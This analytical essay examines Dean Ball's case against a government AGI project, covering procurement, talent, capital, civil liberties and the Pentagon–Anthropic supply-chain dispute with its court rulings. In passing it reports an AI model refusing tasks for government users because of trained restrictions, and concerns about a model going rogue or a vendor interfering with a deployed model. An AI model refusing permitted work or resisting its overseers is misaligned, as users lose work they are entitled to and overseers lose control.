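# Dean Ball on whether government could or should build AGI instead of private labs

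## Who Dean Ball is and what a government AGI project would be

Dean W. Ball is an American writer on AI policy, the author of the newsletter Hyperdimensional and, since July 2026, an executive at OpenAI. He has argued for some time against letting the US government take over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Private companies do this work now, and the few that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. In a government AGI project, the state would direct the building of AGI, using its own staff or contractors. People who argue about such a project tend to conflate whether the government could do the work as well as the labs with whether it should.

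### Ball's career and interests

Ball came to AI from outside computing. He earned a history degree in 2014 and then, according to his *Biography*, worked at the Manhattan Institute, the Calvin Coolidge Presidential Foundation and Stanford's Hoover Institution, where he managed a research programme for state and local governments. In early 2024 he started Hyperdimensional and changed careers. He became a research fellow on AI at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, and then briefly held a nonresident post at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-leaning think tank.

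Ball then joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy as a senior adviser and became the main staff drafter of the AI Action Plan, the administration's AI strategy of July 2025. FedScoop's *OSTP taps policy scholar Dean Ball as AI, emerging tech advisor*, published on 16 April 2025, reports that he announced the appointment on Tuesday, which was 15 April. Dille, writing for the trade publication MeriTalk, also has him joining in mid-April. In Hyperdimensional's *Know Thyself*, Ball called 11 August his last day in government service. That makes his stay a little under four months, though Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, put it at five. Ball gave three reasons for leaving: he doubted that he was the best person to carry out the plan day to day, he thought he could do more for it from outside, and he and his wife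 were expecting their first child. He added that the plan rested on the idea that the private sector would lead in developing American AI, "including many crucial aspects of its governance". He went back to FAI as a senior fellow.

Ball has an interest in this question because on 6 July 2026 he became Head of Strategic Futures at OpenAI, one of the companies that a government project would absorb or displace. He wrote in Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World* that his team works on frontier AI policy, including the relationship between the labs, the federal government and society. He kept the right to publish without OpenAI's approval, except on matters such as litigation and confidential company plans, and wrote that he would have refused the job otherwise. He also wrote that he expected no stark disagreements, because he and the company's leaders share many objectives.

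In July 2026, Ball predicted that the administration would end up creating regulatory risk around the use of Chinese models. White House adviser David Sacks asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture that would benefit his new employer, OpenAI. Ball replied that he had not been recommending the policy, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026). The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group hostile to corporate influence in government, reports that OpenAI spent $2.22 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026. It also points out that Ball has repeatedly backed federal preemption of state AI laws, one of the company's main lobbying aims.

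Ball wrote most of his case against government control before he joined OpenAI, so his salary there can't explain it, but a company may well hire people whose published views already suit it. Readers have more reason to be cautious about the pieces he published after joining. The main one so far is *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay that OpenAI published on 18 November with a note that the views were his own.

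### What Ball expects of AI

Ball takes the prospect of AGI seriously, so his objections to a government project don't rest on dismissing it as hype. In the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in September 2025, he put the chance of superintelligence, which he described as "robustly better than humans in all cognitive domains", at "upwards of 80%, maybe 90%" within 20 years. He thought the field was on course to get there in five to ten years, perhaps a little longer. He expected AI to overtake the best humans in one area after another, at different points between one and ten years away.

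But he doubted the picture, which he associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, of a nearly godlike machine that can design anything inside its own mind and act on the physical world at will. He thought some problems require access to the physical world as well as intelligence, and physical equipment is replaced slowly. The US Navy, for example, has nuclear submarines that it does not plan to retire until the 2050s. He thought the odds of a model going rogue and turning on humanity were low but not zero. In a 2026 interview, Hidden Forces' *AI Governance and the National Security State*, he described a superintelligence whose power would come largely from being embedded in the infrastructure of civilization, rather than a single all-knowing entity.

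In 2025 he worried instead about a slower kind of loss. He thought AI could upset the balance between capital and labour that had let rising output improve people's lives, and leave most people with a narrower range of things to do. He still takes this seriously. *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), in The Harvard Crimson, covers a lecture he gave at Harvard in October 2026. In it, he said that the industry had largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of companies and governing bodies. He said people in the industry share the intuition that this is inevitable, and he urged the audience to reject it.

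These expectations make his position harder to defend. Someone who expects superintelligence within a decade or so has to explain why the state should leave it to a few companies. Part of Ball's explanation is about timing. He told Wiblin that "regulation invites path dependency" and that we are still very far from understanding the shape of the problem. His slower picture of AI's effects also seems to weaken the case for a crash programme. If AI gains its power by spreading through the economy over many years, there is no obvious moment when the state must seize it. This last argument is an inference from his premises.

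### The degrees of state involvement

"Government control" covers arrangements that have little in common, and a person can favour some of them while dreading others.

In the mildest form of government involvement, the state is a customer. The National Security Agency kept its contract with Anthropic in 2026 even while the Pentagon, its parent department, was fighting the company in court. Ball discussed this in a June 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. He doesn't object to the state being a customer, and in 2025 he complained that the military and the frontier labs worked together too little.

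As a regulator, the state sets rules for every developer but leaves development to them. California's SB 53, for example, imposes transparency requirements on frontier labs. As a licensor, the state goes further and decides whether a particular product may be released. Export controls can work this way. In June 2026 the administration imposed them on frontier models with what Ball says was "about 90 minutes' notice", and users of Anthropic's Fable model lost access to it.

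Soft nationalization happens when contracts, licences and orders accumulate until the state is steering a company it does not own. The Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to prioritize contracts needed for national defense, shows how far this could go. Ball conceded in the June 2026 interview that the government could in principle use the act to commandeer the labs' computing power. He thought it wouldn't, because the state and the labs depend on each other and because every bank and university that relies on AI would have a stake in preventing it.

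In a central project, the state sets the goal, pays for the work, and gathers people and machines under one leadership. The usual model is the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb.

The last option is full ownership, or nationalization in the strict sense. Ackerman (2026) called for this in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, arguing that oligarchs should not hold what he regards as a weapon of mass destruction. Equity stakes would be a partial step. President Trump said in June 2026 that the government might take them in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. Days later, Adam Thierer argued against both government control and ownership in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control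 of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Ball's argument depends on how much control the government has over a lab, which can differ from how much of the lab it owns. A government could hold a tenth of a lab's shares and have no say over its research, or own nothing and dictate what the lab trains next. The two best-known proposals for a central project would both leave the companies privately owned.

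### Two proposals for a central project

The first of these was technically a forecast. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays on the future of AI. In one of them, *IV. The Project*, he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He insisted that his main claim was descriptive. He expected officials to step in once they understood what the labs were building, just as they had responded abruptly and expensively to Covid.

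He imagined something like the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the government, the cloud companies and the labs. The labs would merge more or less voluntarily. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He did not expect literal nationalization, though he allowed that it might happen.

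Aschenbrenner also thought the project was necessary, and much of the essay argues for it. He wrote that a startup cannot protect its models from a determined Chinese espionage effort, and that without such protection any American lead is worthless. He did not want a chief executive to have sole command of what would initially be the most powerful military weapon in existence. He also did not trust competing companies to slow down for safety when the evidence was ambiguous. But he was not confident that a government project would be competent, and he called its competence perhaps the most important open variable. Ball's doubts about the state's abilities therefore concern a question that Aschenbrenner, the best-known forecaster of a government project, had already left open.

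The second proposal came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on how trade with China affects national security. The Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, dated 19 November 2024, makes 32 recommendations. The first is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. All 12 members voted for the report, which defines AGI as systems that are at least as good as people across all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

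The Commission wanted Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign funded, multiyear contracts with "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies and others". It also wanted the secretary of defense to give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", the highest priority grade in the system that the Pentagon uses to move its orders to the front of suppliers' queues. The recommendation does not include a government lab, though its name suggests one, and it leaves open who would own the resulting AGI or decide on its use. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea to the others, told Axios (2025), "It has to be contract vehicles with AI companies." He left the details to the executive branch and pointed out that the original Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had also run on contracts with industry.

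Chessen and Martell (2025) also wanted a national effort but thought the Manhattan Project was too narrow a model. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, they preferred Apollo, which they saw as an effort of the whole society.

Aschenbrenner and the Commission both expected people from the existing labs to do most of the building. The claim that the government "couldn't build AGI" is strong if the project is a federal laboratory that hires from scratch on civil service pay. If the government instead pays OpenAI and Anthropic to carry on, the claim also requires some reason to think that the same researchers would do worse work, or leave, once the state was directing them.

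### The capacity claim and the legitimacy claim

Ball's doubts about a government AGI project consist of two separate claims. The capacity claim is that the federal government could not build frontier AI as well or as fast as private labs. The legitimacy claim is that government control of frontier AI would endanger liberty, no matter how competent the government was.

The Manhattan Project shows how each can hold without the other. After Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, officials formed a committee on uranium and then did little. Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 in research funding, and Leo Szilard believed that official sluggishness delayed the project by at least a year. At that stage the government was not up to the task, but it did not threaten anyone's freedom either. The full-scale effort began in December 1941 and produced a working bomb by the summer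 of 1945. The government was now capable, but the people who were supposed to check it were uninformed. Congress as a whole did not know what it was paying for, and neither, as Aschenbrenner notes, did the vice president.

The two claims need different evidence, and reform would affect them differently. Better pay and faster contracting would weaken the capacity claim but not the legitimacy claim, which they might well strengthen, since a government that is good at building powerful AI has more power to abuse. Ball has made the legitimacy claim openly. In the June 2026 interview he warned of "very scary outcomes from a civil liberties perspective" if government monopolized frontier AI, and said he would make the same criticism whoever was president. He has not set out the capacity claim in any one essay, so readers have to piece it together from remarks in essays and interviews, several of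 them about other subjects.

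## Could the federal government match the private labs?

Ball made the remarks behind the capacity claim while discussing topics including how the military adopts software, why European regulators struggled and what a working day in the White House is like. None of the remarks was about a Manhattan Project for AI. The four premises drawn from them, about procurement, talent, bureaucracy and capital, are a reconstruction that he might not accept.

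Ball has twice come close to answering this question directly. In June 2026 he told The Cognitive Revolution that much of the AI Action Plan rested on the idea that "this is happening, and the government's not leading it", so the state had to learn to adapt. Three months earlier he had discussed nationalization in Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*. The interviewer was Nathan Lambert, who builds open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) at the research institute AI2. Ball suspected that the government would not nationalize the labs, partly because American institutions are too chaotic to follow through on their worst ideas. This doubt is about whether Washington could carry out a takeover, and it leaves open how good the labs' work would be afterwards.

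### Buying technology

A project that ran on contracts would depend on the government's skill at procurement. In the September 2025 80,000 Hours interview, Ball said that when procurement becomes part of politics, "you often end up with quite suboptimal outcomes". He was talking about the military, where he thought politicians should decide whether to fight and what end state to seek, but not which equipment to buy. The same worry applies to AGI, since a Congress that paid for the project would want a say in where the data centres went and which companies got the work.

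Ball's other evidence was the military's use of AI. Wiblin asked whether armies might hand over too many decisions to machines, and Ball replied that in government he had seen the opposite problem, the difficulty of getting current AI into military operations at all. He complained that consumer chatbots were being used for military work. The armed forces' hardware came from many vendors, and much of it could not exchange data. The defence company Anduril was building software to connect it, but Ball expected this to take 15 or 20 years even if Anduril succeeded.

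He also described a budget problem. Agencies that had cut staff under Trump had money left over that could have paid for AI to do some of the work. But AI came out of the IT budget, and the agencies could not move staffing money into it.

Within nine months, Ball had softened his view of the military, turning his best example for this premise into a partial counterexample. In June 2026 he said that its adoption of AI "has impressed me to the upside". He said Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, had shrunk missile-targeting teams from 2,000 people to 20.

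The comparison is not very close, because connecting software to old submarines is a different job from training a model in a new data centre. The budget rules would matter more, but Congress could exempt a project it cared about. In his early 2024 essay *The Case for Public AI Infrastructure*, Ball listed better procurement among the things government should build, which suggests he thinks procurement can be fixed.

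### Technical staff

Also in the 80,000 Hours interview, Ball said of regulators that "you have the wrong people in the room." By his account, the European Union passed a 110-page law that amounted to an instruction to do a good job with AI, and when businesses asked what a good job was, officials asked them what they thought. Colorado modelled a law on parts of the European one and then kept delaying it. Ball thought policymakers turn to regulation when they face technical problems because they are not technical people. He said governments would build "very few" of the tools he had earlier listed as likely to make AI safer, which included usage monitoring and better ways to supervise large numbers of AI agents.

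None of the officials he criticized was trying to train a model, so their failings would hurt a government lab only if it recruited people like them or took orders from them. Taking orders from them is the more serious risk. In June 2026, Ball said that about 20 people were improvising the administration's AI rules and that 15 of them lacked much background in the subject. A central project could hire excellent engineers and still have officials like these setting its goals.

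The government does have some first-rate specialists. In the same interview, Ball called the National Security Agency's cyber experts "really quite excellent", even as he criticized the agency's growing role in testing models. The labs may also be unable to match the government on security. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by RAND, a research organization that often works for the Pentagon, that a company may be unable to protect its model weights (a model's trained parameters) from a determined foreign state without government help. A fair comparison has to include security, because an AGI is worth much less to the country that built it if a rival steals it on completion.

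Ball's own career is mixed evidence on whether the government could match the private labs. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, host Nathan Labenz cited him as proof that a newcomer to AI can reach the highest levels of influence in about a year. The White House found him quickly, but he chose to leave after about four months.

### Rules and reaction time

"The fundamental posture of the American government is reactive," Ball told Wiblin, and said he could guarantee this after working there. He didn't mean this entirely as a criticism, because he thought the government in a democracy is supposed to respond to the public's impulses.

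Ball was more critical of the rules that slow the government's own use of AI, including privacy law and the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request official records and can expose an official's questions to a chatbot. He said that the young staffers he knew all used AI for advice anyway, often through personal accounts. He expected government to lag in adopting AI and guessed that most Americans want it to be slow.

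His September 2025 essay on working at the White House describes this slowness most fully. Ball recalled having 20 or 30 minutes to think about each inquiry on his first day. By the end of the first month, he was lucky to have five. In one typical inquiry, a department asked for the White House's advice on $27 million it had found for "technology modernization" and had to spend within three months. Answering well required knowing every statutory limit on the money.

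Drafting the Action Plan took him about two weeks, and the first version was not very different from the final one. The hard part was "clearance", which meant getting the relevant agencies to agree. He had to work out what each agency wanted and settle the main points privately, so that the formal meeting would only confirm them. The plan came out on 23 July, about 14 weeks after he started and some 12 weeks after the first draft, though he had many other duties in that time. He compared the job to getting through the hull of a gigantic ship with a butter knife.

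But Ball worked in an office that coordinates policy and runs no programmes. The head of an AGI project with a budget and a presidential mandate would need far fewer signatures. Some advocates of special projects share Ball's complaint but draw the opposite conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), a post from the think tank where Ball later worked, warned policymakers against "a drawn-out interagency process". It proposed safety work rather than a race to AGI, but the reasoning applies to both. If the normal channels are too slow, the government has a reason to go around them, as it did with the atomic bomb.

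A reactive government can also react in time. Aschenbrenner points out in *Situational Awareness* that many scientists at first dismissed the atomic bomb as a remote possibility, and that the Manhattan Project got under way once experimental results had convinced most of them. He expects something similar with AGI. But AI changes faster than nuclear physics did. Lockwood (2024), who works in the AI infrastructure business, wrote in *A critique of the call for public AI* that policy papers on the subject were often six months out of date, a short lag for a government but a long one for the industry.

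Ball himself gave post-quantum cryptography as an example of government foresight. Quantum computers, once powerful enough, will be able to break today's encryption. Federal standards for replacement methods already exist, and Apple has put such encryption into iMessage. Ball thought this worked because everyone could define the threat in advance with near-mathematical certainty. He said parts of biosecurity and cybersecurity are similar, though less clear-cut.

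He contrasted this with the question of how AI systems will learn new skills on the job. They might hold vastly more text in working memory or update their own parameters as they work, and he thought the two methods would require quite different governance. His point was about regulation, but it also counts somewhat against a government project, because a plan that Congress approves in detail may commit the builders to the wrong method. It counts less against a project whose director can change course. The cryptography example is also limited, since setting a standard is much easier than building an industry.

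### Money and computing power

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ball argued that AGI suits American strengths, whereas he saw China's strength in manufacturing. He said AGI needs "big cloud computing", and the United States has the best cloud companies. It also needs clever finance, and he cited Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was talking about arrangements to add a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week within a few years. The American strengths Ball listed belong mostly to private companies rather than the government.

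In his June 2026 essay *35 thoughts on what has happened and what America should do*, Ball argued that the data-centre boom assumes a worldwide market for American AI. Nobody, he argued, is building $100 billion data centres to serve the hundred or so companies that the government might approve (quoted in Willison, 2026). He was criticising restrictions on who could use frontier models, but the point also applies to a secret government project, which would have no paying customers at all. Taxpayers would have to replace the missing revenue for as long as the project lasted.

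The private labs also have a head start. In the March 2026 interview, Ball and Lambert agreed that the leading American companies would pull further ahead of open-weight developers because of their computing power, data and talent, which Ball called "compounding benefits". If he is right, a government lab that started from nothing would face the same widening gap. But Lambert thought the American companies were spending perhaps ten times as much as their Chinese rivals, and he wondered why their models were only slightly better. Ball said he went back and forth on this.

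A rough comparison, which is not Ball's, shows the size of the funding gap. In 2023 a task force led by the White House asked Congress for $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year, to give academic researchers access to computing power, according to Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023). A $100 billion data centre would cost about 38 times as much as the whole plan.

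The government would also have trouble matching the labs on pay and speed. The General Schedule, the main pay scale for civil servants, tops out just under $200,000 a year, and frontier labs pay their senior researchers far more. Congress funds most agencies one fiscal year at a time, and agencies start drafting their requests more than a year before that year begins. Ball says a frontier model earns its best margins for only a few months before competitors catch up. A lab could release and replace several models before an agency received any of the money it requested.

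These figures describe the government as it usually operates, and a national emergency would change them. *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*, by Berg and Ho for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that a national project could bring forward the growth in computing power by two years. Ball told Wiblin that a shortage of computing power would hold back AI companies for at least five years and quite possibly ten. If he is right, a state that can gather several companies' chips in one place has an advantage over any single lab, which supports Berg and Ho's argument. Ball said in June 2026 that the Action Plan refers indirectly to the military commandeering the country's data centres in a crisis.

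So the capital premise is weak if it means that the United States government could not find the money. It is stronger as a claim about whether the government could sustain the spending. The labs can pay for the next data centre partly with money that customers and investors provide because of what they expect from the last one, whereas a government project would have to go back to Congress for more money.

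In his 2024 essay, Ball wanted the government to build more AI infrastructure. University researchers were falling badly behind. Stanford had only several hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, then the company's latest, while Meta expected to have 350,000 by the end of the year. Ball argued that public research on understanding and controlling AI should at least keep pace with the labs, and he supported the $2.6 billion plan.

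Ball thought the federal government was a suitable builder because it already ran some of the world's largest supercomputers, including Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Frontier runs simulations, such as climate models, and is poorly suited to training the largest AI models, which have to move huge amounts of data between their parts. But the staff at such labs know how to operate very large machines, and he doubted that state governments could easily hire people with that skill.

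A pilot scheme was already paying for researchers to use commercial cloud services. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *The Global Rise of Public AI* (2025), which compares the efforts of nine governments, calls this general approach "outsourced provision". Ball eventually wanted a truly public cloud, because renting from companies like Amazon and Microsoft costs much more in the long run than owning. His position fits a belief that government can run computers for many researchers but is badly placed to lead a commercial race, and is hard to reconcile with a belief that government cannot build AI facilities.

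### If the labs' own people did the work

Much of the case so far assumes that the government would need to build up its own lab, and the most damaging objection to the capacity claim is that it could pay the existing ones instead. Aschenbrenner and the Commission had roughly this in mind, and the programmes they take as models worked this way. DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford for the Manhattan Project, and the University of California managed the laboratory at Los Alamos. In the Apollo programme, North American Aviation built the command module and Grumman built the lunar lander. A project that kept the teams at OpenAI or Anthropic together on their current salaries would avoid the civil service pay scale. It would also begin with their computers and their lead.

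The comparison with the 1940s is imperfect. The Manhattan Project did not have to take over a working business, because there was no commercial atomic bomb industry in 1942. Many of its scientists came from universities during a world war, whereas AI researchers today have shares in their companies and rival employers who want to hire them. A national AI programme would also need political will. Chessen and Martell, who argued for the Apollo model in Lawfare, granted that a large national programme might seem unrealistic while the administration was trying to shrink the government.

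A defender of the capacity claim can reply that much of what a lab knows is tacit, held in people's habits and working relationships and never fully written down. Lambert made a version of this point in March 2026. He thought that releasing the weights of an open model far better than any other would hardly matter to people who lacked the surrounding software, computers costing $100,000 a day to run, and the expertise to turn it all into a working system. He then wondered whether a government could create an open alternative to systems like Anthropic's Claude, and said, "I don't know if you can Manhattan Project this." Lambert's doubt concerned open models. Ball responded by discussing who would want such models and did not address whether a government could make them.

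Ball wrote in 2024 that the top labs had already tried most of the ideas that academics were trying, often on a larger scale, and that many labs were keeping their research secret. In his introduction to the June 2026 interview, Labenz said that Ball joined OpenAI partly because he could not do his best work without access to what people inside the labs know.

Tacit knowledge is a good reason to expect trouble if the government seized a model's weights or opened a rival lab, but a much weaker one if it funded the existing teams and left them in place. Even then, a classified project might exclude some researchers, because many of those in the United States are foreign citizens. Any estimate of how many others would leave is a guess. Scientists at Los Alamos tolerated army security during the war, and many returned to their universities when it ended, so the number would depend heavily on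 whether researchers believed the emergency was real.

Ball's political philosophy suggests another reply. He told Wiblin that government should be restrained because "you want lots of different people to try different things", and only a few of them will succeed. In 2026 he compared a society to many computers working in parallel and called secret, centralized policymaking brittle by comparison. Neither remark was about research labs, but merging the labs would raise the same problem by putting several independent efforts under one management. I find this more persuasive than the argument about resignations, because it applies even if nobody resigns.

 

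The Manhattan Project shows that one management can try several approaches at once, since it pursued different methods of enriching uranium while also making plutonium.

Ball also accepts that pooling can make sense for a country that is behind. In the March 2026 interview he said China's AI companies probably could not keep up with the American frontier separately, especially under US export controls on chips, and would need to centralize their computing power, talent and data in a collective effort. Lambert doubted that China's big technology companies would give up so much. Ball agreed that it would be hard to persuade them but was sure the Chinese government could do it if it chose to. He evidently doesn't think state direction of AI must fail. The United States has more chips and several strong labs, so it would gain less from pooling than China would and lose more competition.

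The argument from talent may also weaken with time. Ball said in September 2025 that labs were already using each model to help make the next, and that this process could get much faster. He expected people to keep supplying the big ideas and reviewing the work, at least in the early stages. As AI takes over more of the research, a government project would need to recruit and retain fewer people, and control of the chips would matter more.

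## Should the government control frontier AI?

Ball would oppose a government AGI project even if it worked. In the March 2026 Interconnects interview, he said that nationalizing the frontier labs could be "one of the most tyrannical things we ever see happen in this country". He didn't expect it to happen, but he worried that officials might panic and do something rash once they took AI seriously. He had long complained that they only pretend to take it seriously, and he admitted that it was fair to accuse him of wanting it both ways.

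### Why Ball distrusts state control

Ball's argument starts with how much people will depend on AI. He told Yascha Mounk, in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, that chatbots and coding agents were already "a profound part of how I express myself", and so part of how he used his right to free speech. What a model will say depends on its alignment, the training that shapes its values and conduct. Ball thought it crazy that the government might decide how to align the models and also watch what he did with them. He asked listeners to imagine a government that owned every bank and could see and control all their spending. He thought many Americans would say they had no liberty in practice.

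Ball has a reason to doubt that legal limits on government snooping would hold for state-owned AI. The federal government runs the mail under such limits, and its agents generally need a warrant to open a sealed letter. But Ball told Mounk that although agencies may not wiretap Americans without a warrant, they can often buy personal data from commercial vendors, and analysing it does not legally count as surveillance. Tracking one ordinary family used to take more of analysts' time than it was worth. AI agents could do it with almost none. People would then lose a protection that depended partly on the work involved, even though the law hadn't changed.

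Ball also thinks the government has mixed motives. He told Lambert that he went into AI policy because he foresaw a long fight over a technology that has real national security implications but that the government would also want for "bad power-seeking reasons". People might use AI to challenge existing power structures, including the government. It can be hard for outsiders to tell a sincere security argument from a pretext.

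Ball also expects interest groups to use a central regulator for their own ends. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he described a future where some people grow rich by owning chokepoints, such as a rule that only a human lawyer may appear in court. A federal office with power over what models may do would be an obvious place to seek such a rule. This worry applies to any strong regulator, but it gets worse if the government also owns the labs and sets their budgets.

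Finally, Ball denies that democratic control and governmental control are the same thing. His main evidence is the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic.

### The two limits and the ultimatum

Anthropic signed a contract in June 2024 that let the military use its Claude models for classified work. The Trump administration expanded it in July 2025, while Ball was working at the White House, though he says he had no role in the deal. The contract barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous weapons, which find, track and kill people with no human involved.

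That autumn, officials told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Judge Rita Lin wrote in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous killing reliably and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

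On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree to provide Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that bars a supplier from some or all defence work on security grounds, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger, while the second treated it as essential to national security.

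Amodei refused. On the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*, thezvi writes that the official notice that followed was much narrower.

### Ball's response in "Clawed"

Ball responded in early March with *Clawed*, a Hyperdimensional essay that begins with his father's death and describes the American republic as being in hospice. Its argument about the contract is more moderate. He wrote that the administration "has a point". Military suppliers often restrict how the armed forces use their products. For example, a satellite service may exclude certain countries, and a jet's warranty may cover only certain flying conditions. But Anthropic's limits felt to him more like policy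 than descriptions of what the product could do. He thought the military probably shouldn't agree to such terms and companies probably shouldn't try to set them, even though two administrations had accepted Anthropic's.

Ball thought the Pentagon's rational response was to cancel its contract with Anthropic and say publicly that limits like Anthropic's were unacceptable. The remaining problem was that the department might come to rely on another contractor's product that used Claude. To prevent this, Ball suggested either guidance telling contractors to avoid subcontractors with policy restrictions, or a new procurement clause to keep such restrictions out of classified AI work, with a procedure for making subcontractors waive them. If Anthropic had kept its restrictions, these measures would have excluded it from all classified defence work. Ball accepted that the Pentagon could refuse to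 buy on Anthropic's terms, but he objected to its punishing the company for offering them.

Read literally, Hegseth's ban would have cut Anthropic off from chips and cloud computing and forced Nvidia, Google and Amazon to sell their stakes in it. Ball called this an announcement of "corporate murder", though he doubted Hegseth had the power to carry it out. He thought the threat undermined private property, because a company that can't set its terms or refuse a deal doesn't really own what it makes. He also expected it to raise the cost of capital for the whole AI industry. The government had not labelled the Chinese developer DeepSeek a supply-chain risk, so in Ball's view it was treating Anthropic as more dangerous than a Chinese company with links to China's military.

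Ball called the episode the first major public debate about who should control frontier AI. He thought public institutions had behaved "erratically, maliciously, and without strategic clarity", so he warned against equating democratic control with government control. The warning is fair but incomplete. Voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic, and Ball doesn't explain in the essay how private control would be any more democratic.

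### What the courts decided

Hegseth had used two different laws against Anthropic, and the company challenged them in two courts.

On 27 August, Lin ruled on one of them, finding that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and gone beyond the statute. The Pentagon originally argued that Anthropic might interfere with Claude once the military was relying on it. By the time of the ruling, it was clear that Anthropic did not have the access to do so, and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that criticized it in the press. At a July hearing, its lawyers had said that AI models are too enormous and opaque for the department to evaluate like hardware, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune's *Judge* (2026).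 That is a serious problem, but it applies to every supplier. Lin added that the department was free to choose another vendor, which was Ball's position in March.

On 25 September a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite conclusion on the second designation by two votes to one. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for excluding Claude. The 2018 law behind this designation covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product. Katsas noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. Lin had examined one of these cases, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and attributed it to the agency's use of the ordinary commercial version.

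Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority held that Anthropic's motives did not matter. The military would need new versions of Claude, and Anthropic would shape each one in training. The majority rejected the free-speech claim because they believed the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. They also accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" rather than examine every use of Claude by every major contractor. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" in light of neighbouring words like "sabotage" and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

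The two rulings can coexist, because the majority in the second had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute she applied. But the majority read the 2018 law as covering an American company with no hostile intent, while Ball had described the designation in March as a power reserved for companies controlled by foreign adversaries. If the majority's reading stands, Ball was wrong about the law, and its broader reach gives him more reason to fear it.

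Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), the law writer Kevin Frazier sided with the company on the statute, arguing that the majority had relied on a dictionary where Congress's own words supported a different reading. On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

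Ball's affiliations give him competing interests here. The Foundation for American Innovation, where he worked at the time, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. OpenAI, which he joined in July, had made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the February ban.

### What the dispute shows about private control

Lin's findings are good evidence for Ball's premise about mixed motives. She concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" and had presented this as a matter of national security. The dispute also shows an advantage of private ownership, because Anthropic could refuse, argue its case in public and sue, whereas the director of a national laboratory who refused the same order could lose the job.

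But a company's refusal protects the public only if its competitors refuse too. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns. The government could also threaten Anthropic's survival without owning it, so private ownership offers less protection against soft nationalization than against open nationalization. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department official, told Politico that the episode could be the first step toward partial nationalization of the industry, according to techyes' *Anthropic vs. the Pentagon*.

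The Pentagon's defenders also have a reasonable case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026), a senior fellow at the Trump-aligned think tank America First Policy Institute, argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of mission-critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. A commander can't plan operations around a tool that may not carry out an order. Ball had already conceded most of this in March, so he disagrees with the Pentagon largely about the remedy.

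### The arguments for nationalization

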